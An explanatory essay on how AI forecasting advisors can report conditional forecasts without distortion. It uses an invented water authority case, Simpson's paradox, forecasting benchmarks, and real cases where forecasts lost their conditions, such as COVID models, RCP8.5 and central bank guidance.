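# How AI advisors can convey conditional forecasts to decision makers without distortion

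## What a conditional forecast says and where it gets distorted

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens. The answer to "Will the Democrats win the next election?" is an ordinary forecast, while the answer to "If the Democrats win, how likely is a stock market crash?" is a conditional one. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) uses similar examples in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and finds conditional forecasts more exciting because they bear directly on policy. Forecasters write the conditional probability as P(outcome | condition) and read the bar as "given". Each case the forecast covers, such as "restrictions" or "no restrictions", is called a branch.

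Anyone with a choice to make can get a forecast conditional on each option and compare the results. AI systems already give conditional forecasts on request, and three companies that sell AI forecasting (FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic) offer them as a feature. Here, "advisor" means the AI system that gives the forecast, and "reader" means the person who receives it and makes the decision. An accurate advisor can still leave a reader believing something false, so better forecasting alone won't prevent distortion.

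### Probability, calibration and the Brier score

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), and people often write it as a percentage. A fair die shows a six with probability 1/6, so 600 throws give about 100 sixes. For a one-time event, such as a particular election result or drought, the probability measures how strongly the forecaster expects it. In betting terms, someone who gives a drought a probability of 0.3 regards 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the drought comes.

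A conditional probability counts only the cases in which the condition holds. If 30 of 100 spring mornings are cloudy, and rain follows on 12 of those days, then P(rain | cloudy morning) is 12/30, or 0.4. In general, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), which here is 0.12 / 0.30. Swapping A and B can change the probability. If rain also falls on three of the days that began clear, there are 15 rainy days in all, and P(cloudy morning | rain) is 12/15, or 0.8.

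The overall probability must also equal the sum of the branch probabilities, each weighted by the chance of its condition. Molly Hickman (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, uses this rule to draw out what experts think. An expert first gives an event a 10% chance, then considers a related event that would change that probability, and works out that the new answers imply 13%. For example, the expert might give the related event a 20% chance, and the main event a 45% chance if the related event happens and 5% if it doesn't, which gives 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.13.

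Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives 200 events a 30% chance, about 60 of them happen. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on what experts owe decision makers, contrasts the calibration of two professions. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when US weather forecasters give rain a 70% chance, it follows about 70% of the time. Philip Tetlock, who spent years collecting predictions from foreign policy experts, found that the experts were generally overconfident. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 15 days in 100, a forecaster who says "15%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

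The Brier score also penalizes that sort of laziness. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on ten days and rain falls on seven. Each wet day scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each dry day scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives October 2025 scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, the unusually accurate amateurs and professionals identified in Tetlock's tournaments, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, which newer systems have since overtaken. Forecasters' scores are comparable only on similar questions, because harder questions raise everyone's score.

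### A water authority's summer

An invented case gives all this something to work on. A water authority must decide in spring whether to restrict water use over the summer. It fears an emergency shortage, and it asks an AI advisor how likely one is with restrictions and without. The advisor's numbers, and the authority's past practice, are these:

| Type of summer | Chance of this type | Chance of shortage with restrictions | Chance of shortage without restrictions | Share of past summers of this type with restrictions |
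|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Normal | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 10% |

Each shortage figure carries two conditions, the weather and the restrictions, and the authority controls only the restrictions.

### From the estimate to the decision

A forecast passes through four stages: the advisor's estimate, the message that conveys it, the belief the reader forms, and the authority's vote. The communication error is the difference between the advisor's probability and the reader's probability after reading the message. If the advisor's probability for a dry summer without restrictions is 0.60 and the reader comes away with 0.80, the error is 0.20, regardless of how accurate the 0.60 was.

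Besides being badly calibrated, estimates can contradict each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models for probabilities about stock returns, usually asking each question in a new session. They computed the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at the models' odds. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and coherent probabilities never allow one. In one especially bad draw, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a return in either range, although the first two add up to 0.7833. The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2% of the stake for the most coherent model to about 20% for the least coherent.

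The contradictions grew when Andrews and Sarkar added questions that linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase them tenfold. They tested joint events, not "if" questions, but a conditional probability is a joint probability divided by the probability of the condition, so the problem probably affects conditional forecasts too. A manager who asks about each branch in a separate chat may get probabilities for the summer that are inconsistent with each other. A consistent set of forecasts can still be wrong, as when a forecaster is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

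A good estimate can lose its meaning in the wording of the message. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, an analyst on the board that produced it, asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind when they agreed to the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to the *Issues in Science and Technology* essay. Readers could not have recovered the intended number from the phrase, because the writers had not agreed on one. At a panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock gave the same range for "a distinct possibility" and added that prominent experts have little incentive to be more exact, because they can be proved wrong if they give a number.

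In a dry summer, the water authority faces a 0.40 chance of shortage with restrictions and a 0.60 chance without them. "A serious possibility" could describe either chance, so using the phrase for both would hide the difference the authority asked about. A message can also lose its condition when people pass it on, so that "60% if the summer is dry and we do nothing" becomes "60%". If the forecast is shown as a map, readers may mistake the edge of the shaded area for the limit of the danger.

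Readers can also take in the number and mistake what it is about. People have a feeling for 70%, the essay argues, but many don't know whether a 70% chance of rain refers to the share of the day, the share of the area, or the chance of measurable rain at the weather station. (In the United States it is the last.)

People can easily mistake alarm about how bad an outcome would be for a statement about how likely it is, as may have happened with bird flu. In October 2005, before a meeting on the H5N1 virus, researchers asked the participants how likely the virus was to begin spreading efficiently between humans within three years. Most of the public health experts said around 10%, while the technology experts gave higher figures. The essay suggests that the technology experts had noticed how worried the health experts were and inferred a high probability. This is a conjecture, since the survey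 recorded only the gap, but it is plausible because a 10% chance was worrying enough given an expected death rate of 15% among the infected.

Errors of this kind are hard to catch afterwards because one outcome cannot refute a forecast of 10% or of 70%. A reader who thinks the expert meant 70% rather than 10% will judge the expert an alarmist when no pandemic arrives, and will discount the next warning.

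Even if the authority believes the correct probabilities, it must still decide how many brown lawns one avoided shortage is worth, because the table does not show that. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official on the Harvard panel, wanted prediction to carry her "up to the point of decision" and human judgment to take over there. Errors of equal size can also do unequal harm at this stage. Suppose the authority books emergency tankers whenever it thinks a shortage more likely than not. If the true probability is 0.60, believing 0.75 doesn't change its decision, but believing 0.45, an equally large error, keeps it from booking them.

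### How good the estimates are now

The estimate has improved fastest of the four stages. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that leads it through a long research process. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several such systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

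Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the human scores date from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, which suggests that the model was copying them.

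A contest with fresh human forecasts avoids the stale baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *Not So Fast* cites the professionals' "large margin" in these contests as evidence for its side, but that margin has gone. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. For ordinary questions, "roughly level with professionals" is a fair description.

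Good Judgment's other complaint, that benchmark questions differ from the ones decision makers ask, matters more for an advisor. Alexander reports in his November 2026 essay that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, almost as if they had misunderstood the concept. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems had probably not caught up with top superforecasters on conditional questions, and expected gradual improvement. A new benchmark was still some months away.

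Conditional forecasts are difficult partly because they are hard to score. If the authority imposes restrictions, nobody sees the same summer without them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids this problem by using simulated worlds. The simulator runs a world up to a certain point, the model reads a report on its state and answers questions about its future, and the simulator then runs the world forward. It can also rerun the same world with one thing changed. In a small pilot in the paper's June 2026 version, Claude Opus 4.5 received either a real change to reason about or an "if" clause that changed nothing. The empty clause barely affected its Brier score, but the real change made the score much worse. The model's difficulty was therefore in working out what the change would do, not in handling the word "if". One pilot with an older model is weak evidence, but it fits the institute's finding.

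In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the published plans of economics experiments and asked how large the effects would be. The 1,459 questions came from 36 papers whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The forecasts clearly beat simple guesses of "no effect" and "the average effect in other papers", and the models' uncertainty ranges contained the true result about as often as they should. An effect is the difference in outcome between two options, so these forecasts are close to what a decision maker wants. But the plans described the treatment, the outcome and the people involved in great detail, and a water authority would rarely give a chatbot that much information.

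### Two proposed uses

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, wants forecasts to be as easy to get as search results. Its *Design sketches* (2026) describes a tool that takes a loose question ("How good will UK AI be in two years?"), turns it into several precise ones, and forecasts each. The tool then translates the results into a format that suits the user and explains how the precise questions may differ from what the user had in mind. A companion tool would run hundreds of simulated futures for a proposed action and let the user explore "what if" alternatives. The translation step is the message stage of the chain, and *Design sketches* doesn't explain how to do it well. Forethought does warn that readers may come to trust such tools too much and make badly calibrated decisions.

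In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes giving conditional forecasts legal force. An outside agency would run several AI evaluators with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator would forecast the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months given that the company goes ahead, for example P(biodisaster | deployment). A high enough probability would trigger a pause, which would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

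In Abaluck's example, the condition in "P(biodisaster | deployment)" is that OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 for general use before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people, anywhere in the world, by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. An official who sees only the formula on a dashboard could easily miss that the forecast assumes a release without those safeguards, and would then read it as a judgment of the model itself.

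The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a similar scheme, a public dashboard on which four leading models forecast catastrophes. In September 2026, their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47%. The forecast was 1.42 times as high on the condition that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of each model's own expectations. A regulator can't simply choose that condition, but the project's white paper also tries out forecasts conditional on policies.

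Abaluck concedes a limit that also applies to the water authority. A regulator who learns that the probability of disaster given deployment is high knows that some action is needed, but not which one. To choose, the regulator would need to know how each possible remedy would change that probability, which is different from knowing what usually accompanies the remedy.

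## Saying whether the forecast is about an effect or a correlation

Suppose the advisor answers the water authority from an unrealistically good historical record of 2,000 summers that match the authority's table exactly. Of these, 600 were dry and 1,400 were normal. Past managers tended to restrict water when reservoirs were low and a drought looked likely, so they restricted it in 480 of the dry summers and only 140 of the normal ones.

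| Type of summer | Restricted summers | Emergencies among them | Unrestricted summers | Emergencies among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 480 | 192 | 120 | 72 |
| Normal | 140 | 7 | 1,260 | 126 |
| All | 620 | 199 (32%) | 1,380 | 198 (14%) |

The advisor can truthfully report that P(shortage | restrictions) is 32% and P(shortage | no restrictions) is 14%. A board that reads these figures as the risk under each of its two options will conclude that restrictions more than double the risk of a shortage, and it will decide against restricting water use.

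That would be a mistake. If the authority restricted water in all 2,000 summers, emergencies would occur in 40% of the dry ones and 5% of the normal ones, for a total of 240 + 70 = 310 emergencies, or 15.5% of summers. If it never restricted water, they would occur in 60% of the dry summers and 10% of the normal ones, for a total of 360 + 140 = 500, or 25%. Restricting water would therefore prevent 190 emergencies, even though it looked like the worse option in the record.

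The record is accurate. Restrictions help in both dry and normal summers, but 77% of the restricted summers were dry, compared with 9% of the unrestricted ones. The restricted group therefore looks bad because of the dry weather rather than the restrictions. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The number the board needs is an effect forecast, the probability of an outcome if the decision maker brings the condition about. The usual notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is P(outcome | do(condition)). In the example, the two kinds of forecast differ only in the weight they give to a dry summer:

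- P(shortage | restrictions) = 0.77 × 0.40 + 0.23 × 0.05 ≈ 0.32
- P(shortage | do(restrictions)) = 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.155

The 0.77 is the share of dry summers among summers with restrictions, and the 0.30 is the chance of a dry summer this year. Voting for restrictions doesn't change the weather, so the board should use 0.30. The correction is this easy only because weather is the only common cause of restrictions and shortages in the example. A real advisor would have to find all such common causes, and it might not have data on them.

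The 32% is still the right number for a tanker company in the next county that hears about the restrictions and knows nothing else. It should take them as a sign of a dry summer and get its trucks ready. FutureSearch's customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, makes the same distinction. It recommends a conditional forecast for questions about how the world might turn out, and a separate "decision" function for customers who control the condition themselves.

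The guide also tells customers that if the forecasts for the two branches are nearly identical, the condition doesn't bear on the outcome. That can be false for someone who controls the condition. Suppose past managers had imposed restrictions in half of the dry summers and a quarter of the normal ones. Emergencies would then have occurred in 21% of summers with restrictions and 21% of those without. The restrictions would look useless, although they would still cut the risk from 25% to 15.5%.

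### A pause that seems to cause disasters

The same thing happens with questions that nobody can answer from a table. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a prompt written as if by a senior policymaker who was deciding whether to back a legislative pause on frontier AI training. In response, Claude Opus 5 gave a 62% chance of an event, caused primarily by AI, that does more than $1 billion in damage if the United States enacted a pause before the end of 2026, and an 8% chance if it didn't.

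The model's written reasoning shows that this forecast describes a correlation, though most people would take it to mean that a pause makes a disaster about eight times as likely. The model gave the pause only a 1.5% chance of passing, since the executive and the Republican Congress both opposed that sort of intervention. If a pause passed anyway within weeks, the most likely explanation was a shock that "snapped the political system", and a shock of that size would probably come with a lot of damage. The author thinks the forecast was well reasoned and blames the question, which seems right.

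The three figures imply an overall disaster probability of 0.015 × 0.62 + 0.985 × 0.08, or about 8.8%, so news of a disaster would raise the chance of a pause from 1.5% to about 11%. "Pauses cause disasters" and "disasters cause pauses" fit these probabilities equally well, and a policymaker who sees only the 62% and the 8% can't tell which one the forecaster believes.

In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the blogger Dynomight argues that a prediction market's price can reflect a correlation rather than an effect. A prediction market lets people bet on an event, and its price serves as a probability. In a conditional market, everyone gets their money back unless the condition comes true. Dynomight imagines such a market on a climate treaty, in which traders think emissions are more likely to rise if the treaty becomes law. They may believe that the treaty backfires, or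 that it does nothing and rising emissions scare voters into demanding it.

A decision can also reveal something about the person who makes it. A play-money market in 2022 implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks traders probably expected the no-fly zone itself to raise the risk. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were in an aggressive mood and might send tanks next, and that could have produced the same prices.

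### Four requirements and a prompt

FutureSearch's answer is a product it calls decision forecasts. The company doesn't claim to have solved the problem in general. It restricts the product to cases that meet four requirements:

- One specific person is deciding. With a committee, the forecaster starts to reason about what must have happened to make the committee agree.
- The decider supplies the context, such as the full text of a grant application.
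- The decision is soon. Otherwise the forecaster has to guess how the world will change before the decision comes.
- The decision is hard to undo. If it isn't, "no legislation this month" may just mean legislation next month.

The product then adds instructions to the question. They begin "Imagine you are in the room with the decision maker" and tell the model that it will influence an imminent decision. The model must forecast the outcome under each alternative as a separate hypothetical, counting everything that follows from the decision, including other people's reactions. A public grant, for instance, may attract other funders. Customers can change these defaults, so a donor who plans to give anonymously can tell the model to leave out any effect on their reputation.

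The question "What would my donation cause?" can mean several things, depending on whether follow-on funding counts and whether the donor also plans to advise the grantee. FutureSearch admits it once made the easy mistake of treating the answer as a single well-defined number.

There is little evidence that the prompt works. FutureSearch writes that the prompt seems to do as well as a great human forecaster giving advice, but bases this on the reasoning its staff have read. The track record it cites belongs to the underlying forecaster, and doesn't show that the added paragraph makes its forecasts about effects rather than correlations. The company has a commercial interest, and its evidence doesn't fully support its claim to have "effectively" removed the risk of a misleading correlation. To its credit, it says it didn't fix the example of the AI pause, in which Congress, a large committee,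 could repeal what it passed.

The water authority easily meets two of the requirements, because it can hand over its reservoir data and it votes this spring. But the decision belongs to a board, which may be divided. If everyone knows that the board would restrict water only after an alarming report from its engineers, then the condition "the board restricts water" is evidence that such a report exists. Restrictions are also easy to reverse. A board that declines them in May can impose them in July, so the "no restrictions" branch may include summers with restrictions for half their length. An advisor that used the prompt without settling this would give a precise forecast without making clear what "no restrictions" means.

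### What the argument about markets adds

The second half of Dynomight's complaint is about incentives. It appears most clearly in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), which criticizes the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions by conditional markets. In its example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People trade contracts on both coins, and the organizer flips only the coin whose contract has the higher price at the close. Contracts on that coin pay $1 for heads, and buyers of contracts on the other coin get refunds.

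Coin A is the better bet on heads, but traders should pay more for coin B. If they expect the truth about coin B to come out before the close, a buyer at price p has a 59% chance of winning $1 and a 41% chance of getting p back. The break-even price solves p = 0.59 + 0.41p, which gives p = $1. Bolton Bailey set up this market on Manifold, a play-money site, and *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders soon pushed coin B to about 90%. (The same article calls the set-up an edge case, because real decisions seldom come with known odds and a scheduled revelation.)

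In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices go wrong in this example and says the problem arises when someone decides using information that arrived after traders set the prices. He proposes letting people with inside information trade and announcing the timing of a decision just before making it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can offer "wait and decide later" as a third option at each step.

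*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that these remedies fail even when the market itself makes the decision. Its example is a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. Traders may expect the market to approve such a wasteful project only when the economy is strong, so they bid up the "approve" contracts, and the project goes ahead.

Most of this dispute is about traders who get refunds. An AI advisor isn't in that position, because nobody cancels its forecast if the board votes the other way. It can answer the question about effects as long as someone asks it, and FutureSearch's prompt is a reasonable way to ask.

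Hidden information is a problem for AI advisors too. In a passage that Dynomight quotes, Hanson warned in 2013 that when decision makers know things that traders don't, the decision itself becomes evidence about what they know. FutureSearch's demand for context serves the same purpose as Hanson's rule that insiders should trade. An advisor that has already seen the engineers' report learns nothing more about the weather from the board's vote. But this works only to the extent that the board is candid, because a model can't learn what the people in the room know just by imagining itself there.

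Requiring that the decision be made soon rules out cases in which the outcome causes the decision, but not cases in which something else causes both. Dynomight gives the example of a bad chief executive whom everyone would like to see fired. A billionaire has just bought the company and is rumored to hate the chief executive and to want to wreck the firm out of spite. If the chief executive is fired next month, the rumor is probably true and the share price will probably fall over the next two years, even though the firing itself was good for the company.

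Randomization is the only remedy that deals with common causes nobody has thought of. Dynomight suggests announcing that a 20-sided die will decide whether the bets count. If it lands on 20, a coin flip makes the decision and the bets stand. Otherwise, the bettors get refunds and the decision maker chooses freely. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes doing this 0.1% of the time, but its commenters object that few traders would bother with a market that almost never pays out. One commenter adds that the scheme works only on people who agree to it. Someone who wants to know what would happen if Apple sued them, for example, can't randomize Apple's decision. A water authority couldn't reasonably randomize its response to an emergency, but it might randomize minor restrictions among similar districts and give the advisor the results.

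### How well AI systems forecast interventions

A forecast can be wrong even when the question correctly asks about an effect. *ForecastBench-Sim* can test this directly because its simulated worlds also show what would have happened under the choice not made, which a real decision maker never sees. The June 2026 version used Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-run civilizations compete. In one pilot, the researchers edited a saved game to turn a civilization's government into a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. Because they made the change themselves instead of selecting games in which it had happened, the forecasts are about P(outcome | do(condition)).

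Nine models forecast the altered games slightly better when they took the change into account. Their average scores improved by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The placebo test on Claude Opus 4.5, which compared a real change with an empty "if" clause, gives a rough idea of the remaining error. The model's Brier score was 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with the empty clause and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. The last score is worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to every question. The researchers describe these pilots as demonstrations.

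The November version of *ForecastBench-Sim* has a stronger test, which uses Starsim to simulate the spread of a disease person by person. Models read a report on a region of 5,000 people at day 20 of an epidemic, then forecast the number of new infections by day 40 or day 60 if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. *ForecastBench-Sim* gets the true distributions by running each region forward 1,000 times at each level of coverage.

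All 23 models with complete answers beat a crude baseline that ignored the vaccine, and the more capable models generally did better. The baseline scored 2.86 on an error scale where zero is perfect. The models' average error was 0.34 at 90% vaccine coverage, 0.69 at 50% and 1.08 at 25%. This makes sense because near-universal vaccination stops most epidemics, while a partial measure, such as water restrictions, leaves room for many outcomes.

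These scores combine two skills, predicting the epidemic and predicting the vaccine's effect on it. The first was hard even without a vaccine, when only 7 of 24 models beat a textbook epidemic equation that used the same report. The researchers also asked for the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could, so the models may do better with more reasoning.

In the same paper, 24 models answered ordinary conditional questions about Freeciv. Each model made a forecast, learned one true fact about the next 30 turns, such as a civilization losing three cities, and forecast again. When the fact shifted the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, they would have scored about as well by keeping their first forecast. If this holds outside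 the game, a board can put some trust in an advisor's view that restrictions help, but much less in its estimate that they help by 9.5 percentage points.

Planners also use time-series models, which take a history of numbers and a proposed future setting, such as a price or a valve position, and forecast what follows. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) tested whether four of these models forecast effects or correlations, using criteria fixed in advance. Bai generated artificial histories in which a third variable drove both the setting and the outcome, and others in which the setting varied at random. A model that forecast effects would give the same answer for both kinds of history.

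None of them did. When the control had no effect, the four models' forecasts showed effects of 0.44 to 0.72 with the first kind of history and no effect with the randomized kind. Ordinary regression, which also mistakes the correlation for an effect here, gave 0.42. Supplying the future values of the third variable eliminated regression's error, but Amazon's model, Chronos-2, kept 58% of its error and TiRex-2 kept all of it. The models' internal states often contained the necessary information. Bai could tell from Chronos-2's internal states, with 96% accuracy, whether a history was randomized, but the model's forecasts didn't use that information.

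The models also underestimated real effects when tested on physical equipment. In a small wind tunnel with a known relation between fan load and air pressure, they predicted only a fifth to a half of the true response, and in a light tunnel 60% to 80% of it. So a manager who tries out settings on such a model may see effects that don't exist or miss most of one that does. Further training on 3,000 artificial series with randomized controls helped. One version of this training cut Chronos-2's error from confounding by 52% to 61% and made its ordinary forecasts only 1% to 3% worse. A heavier version cut the error further but made the model predict 1.6 to 2.1 times the true response in the light tunnel.

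Bai also gives a reason to expect such failures, proving that a time-series model that perfectly learns to predict the next value in historical data will answer "what if" questions with correlations, unless it sees the common causes and uses them. Training probably has the same effect on any AI forecaster if it rewards answers to conditional questions that have resolved in the real world, because the correlational answer scores better on those questions.

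The effect of a measure is even harder to forecast when nobody has tried it before. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and time-series models on simulated data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks. It measured skill as the improvement over a forecast that repeats the last value. Skill ranged from 48% to 85% when the future event repeated settings from the history, but from −7% to 50% when it went beyond them. Language models did best overall, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 72.5%. An advisor with data on many hosepipe bans may therefore forecast the effect of another one much better than the effect of a first ban on industrial use.

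The economics forecasts that Vivalt collected are still the most encouraging evidence, but for those the models had a detailed plan of each experiment. Working out how to estimate an effect from messy records is a different skill, and *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that models were weak at it. The study asked models to design studies of real policies and compared their designs with those of 744 published papers. GPT-5.1, the best model tested but now an old one, chose the right statistical model 49.3% of the time.

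### Writing the forecast

Before giving any number, the advisor should settle four things with the board.

The condition should name who acts. "If the board imposes restrictions" describes a choice, whereas "if restrictions are in force" leaves unclear how they came about. The advisor should then ask what would lead the board to make that choice, and whether the same thing also affects the risk of a shortage. Here, low reservoirs and a dry outlook do both, so the advisor needs to know the reservoir levels and the weather outlook before it forecasts the risk with or without restrictions.

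It should specify when the action starts and how long it lasts. It should also specify the alternative, because "no restrictions" could mean none all summer or none until July. If the board plans to revisit the decision in July, that is a third option, much like Hanson's "wait", and needs its own forecast.

Finally, the advisor should say whether the forecast includes other people's reactions to the decision. Residents may fill their bathtubs the night before a ban, and farmers may drill wells. If a board wants to know what its vote will lead to, the forecast should include these reactions, as the figures in the example do.

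Sometimes the advisor has only the historical pattern and no way to separate the effect from the weather. It should then say that restricted summers had more emergencies, that managers restricted mostly in dry years, and that the comparison doesn't show what restrictions do. For this authority it can do better:

> If the board restricts water use from 1 May to 30 September, the chance of an emergency shortage this summer is 15.5%; if it imposes no restrictions in those months, the chance is 25%. These figures estimate the effect of the board's choice, including how residents and farmers would react. They differ from the record of past summers because earlier boards mostly restricted water in dry years.

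## Keeping the condition attached to the number

A board member who repeats that forecast to a reporter will probably shorten it to "a 25% chance of a shortage", and the next person may say the authority expects a shortage.

Dropping a condition does the most harm when the condition is unlikely. A reader who remembers the 60% chance of a shortage in a dry summer without restrictions, but forgets that it assumes a dry summer, will think a shortage is more likely than not, although the chance without restrictions is only 25%. A reader who mistakes "if" for "and" will think there is a 60% chance of both a dry summer and a shortage, when the correct figure is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. Another reader may take the forecast to mean that a dry summer is coming.

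### Forecasts that lost their conditions

In March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, simulated the coronavirus epidemic under different policies. With no controls and no change in people's behaviour, a case they called unlikely, they expected 2.2 million deaths in the United States and 510,000 in Great Britain. Their British totals, assuming that each early case infects 2.4 other people, were:

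| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No measures, no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Best three-month package to slow the spread | about 250,000 |
| Isolation, household quarantine and general distancing, over two years | 85,000 to 98,000 |
| The same plus school closures | 8,700 to 39,000 |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on how early distancing and school closures begin. On 25 March, two days after Britain locked down, Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths might stay below 20,000, a figure already within the range in the table's last row. The Washington Times (2020) nevertheless reported a "startling turnaround". The Daily Wire's *Epidemiologist Behind Highly-Cited Coronavirus Model Drastically Downgrades Projection* mentioned the condition in its second paragraph but not in its headline. The original headline suggested that Ferguson had called his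 own model wrong.

The next day, Deborah Birx of the White House coronavirus task force told reporters that the British team had "adjusted" its number from half a million to 20,000. She said the administration was looking into the adjustment in great detail, according to the Washington Examiner (2020). The team had made no such adjustment. The two figures came from different scenarios in the same paper, as National Review explained at the time. Ferguson had revised his estimate of how fast the virus spread, but upward, and he said in a statement that he still expected up to about 500,000 deaths without controls. The confusion lasted. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, a paper on the careful use of models, counts Imperial's model among those that "wildly exaggerated" outcomes such as daily deaths, and doesn't mention the condition in that passage.

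Nobody can check the forecast of 510,000 deaths, because it assumed no controls and Britain did impose them. Still, Ferguson and colleagues could have made the misreading harder. Their prose gives death totals for the two worst scenarios, while the totals for the stricter policies appear only in tables. A journalist who skipped the tables would have seen only the big numbers.

A misleading label replaced the condition attached to the climate scenario RCP8.5. Researchers built it in 2011 as one of four hypothetical emissions paths for climate model experiments. It was a "very high baseline emission scenario", not a forecast, according to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*. It leads to more than 4°C of warming by 2100. Studies and news stories often called it "business as usual", which sounds like what will happen if nobody does anything special.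 Rutgers' *Why Scientists Retired the Dire Climate Scenario Used for Over a Decade* notes that it became a common benchmark although nobody had intended it as the most likely outcome.

In April 2026, the group that coordinates scenarios for Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports published a new set whose highest emissions are lower than before (Carbon Brief, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). The scientists called the old levels "implausible" given the falling cost of renewables, new climate policies and recent emissions. President Trump then posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck* that the IPCC doesn't develop the scenarios and had published no such admission. A White House order of May 2025 had already listed RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science.

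The scientists lowered the probability of the condition. Their judgment that those emissions won't happen doesn't refute the estimate of how much warming they would cause, and climate policy is one of the reasons they won't happen. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) note that the new scenario paper cites an argument they published in 2020. Pielke, a long-standing critic, stresses in *The Retreat Continues* (2026) how heavily research and policy relied on the retired scenarios, and reports that the highest scenario now has less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5. His complaint is fair, because if researchers spend fifteen years using a scenario without saying how likely it is, many readers will assume that it's likely. But retiring the scenarios doesn't mean the danger has gone, since current projections still point to 2.5 to 3°C of warming.

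Conditional forecasts are awkward for central banks because the banks control the condition. The Bank of England has published inflation forecasts that assume its interest rate will follow the path that financial markets expect. Suppose such a forecast puts inflation at 1.5% in two years, below the 2% target. This is a hint that the Bank considers the expected rates too high and may set lower ones. A reader who ignores the assumption will instead conclude that the Bank expects inflation of 1.5%.

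Bernanke (2024) reviewed the practice at the Bank's request in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*. According to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE to Shift to Scenario Analysis*, he advised the Bank to give less prominence to the forecast based on market rates and to publish alternative scenarios regularly. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) goes further. If policymakers won't disclose the rates they expect to set, it recommends a forecast that uses rates calculated by the model.

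Throughout 2021, the Reserve Bank of Australia said that it didn't expect the conditions for a rate rise, such as faster wage growth, to be met "until 2024 at the earliest". Many people understood this as a promise not to raise rates before 2024, and some relied on it when they took out home loans. The bank began raising rates in May 2022. That November its governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to those borrowers, as AFR's *Lowe apologises for interest rate guidance* (2022) reported.

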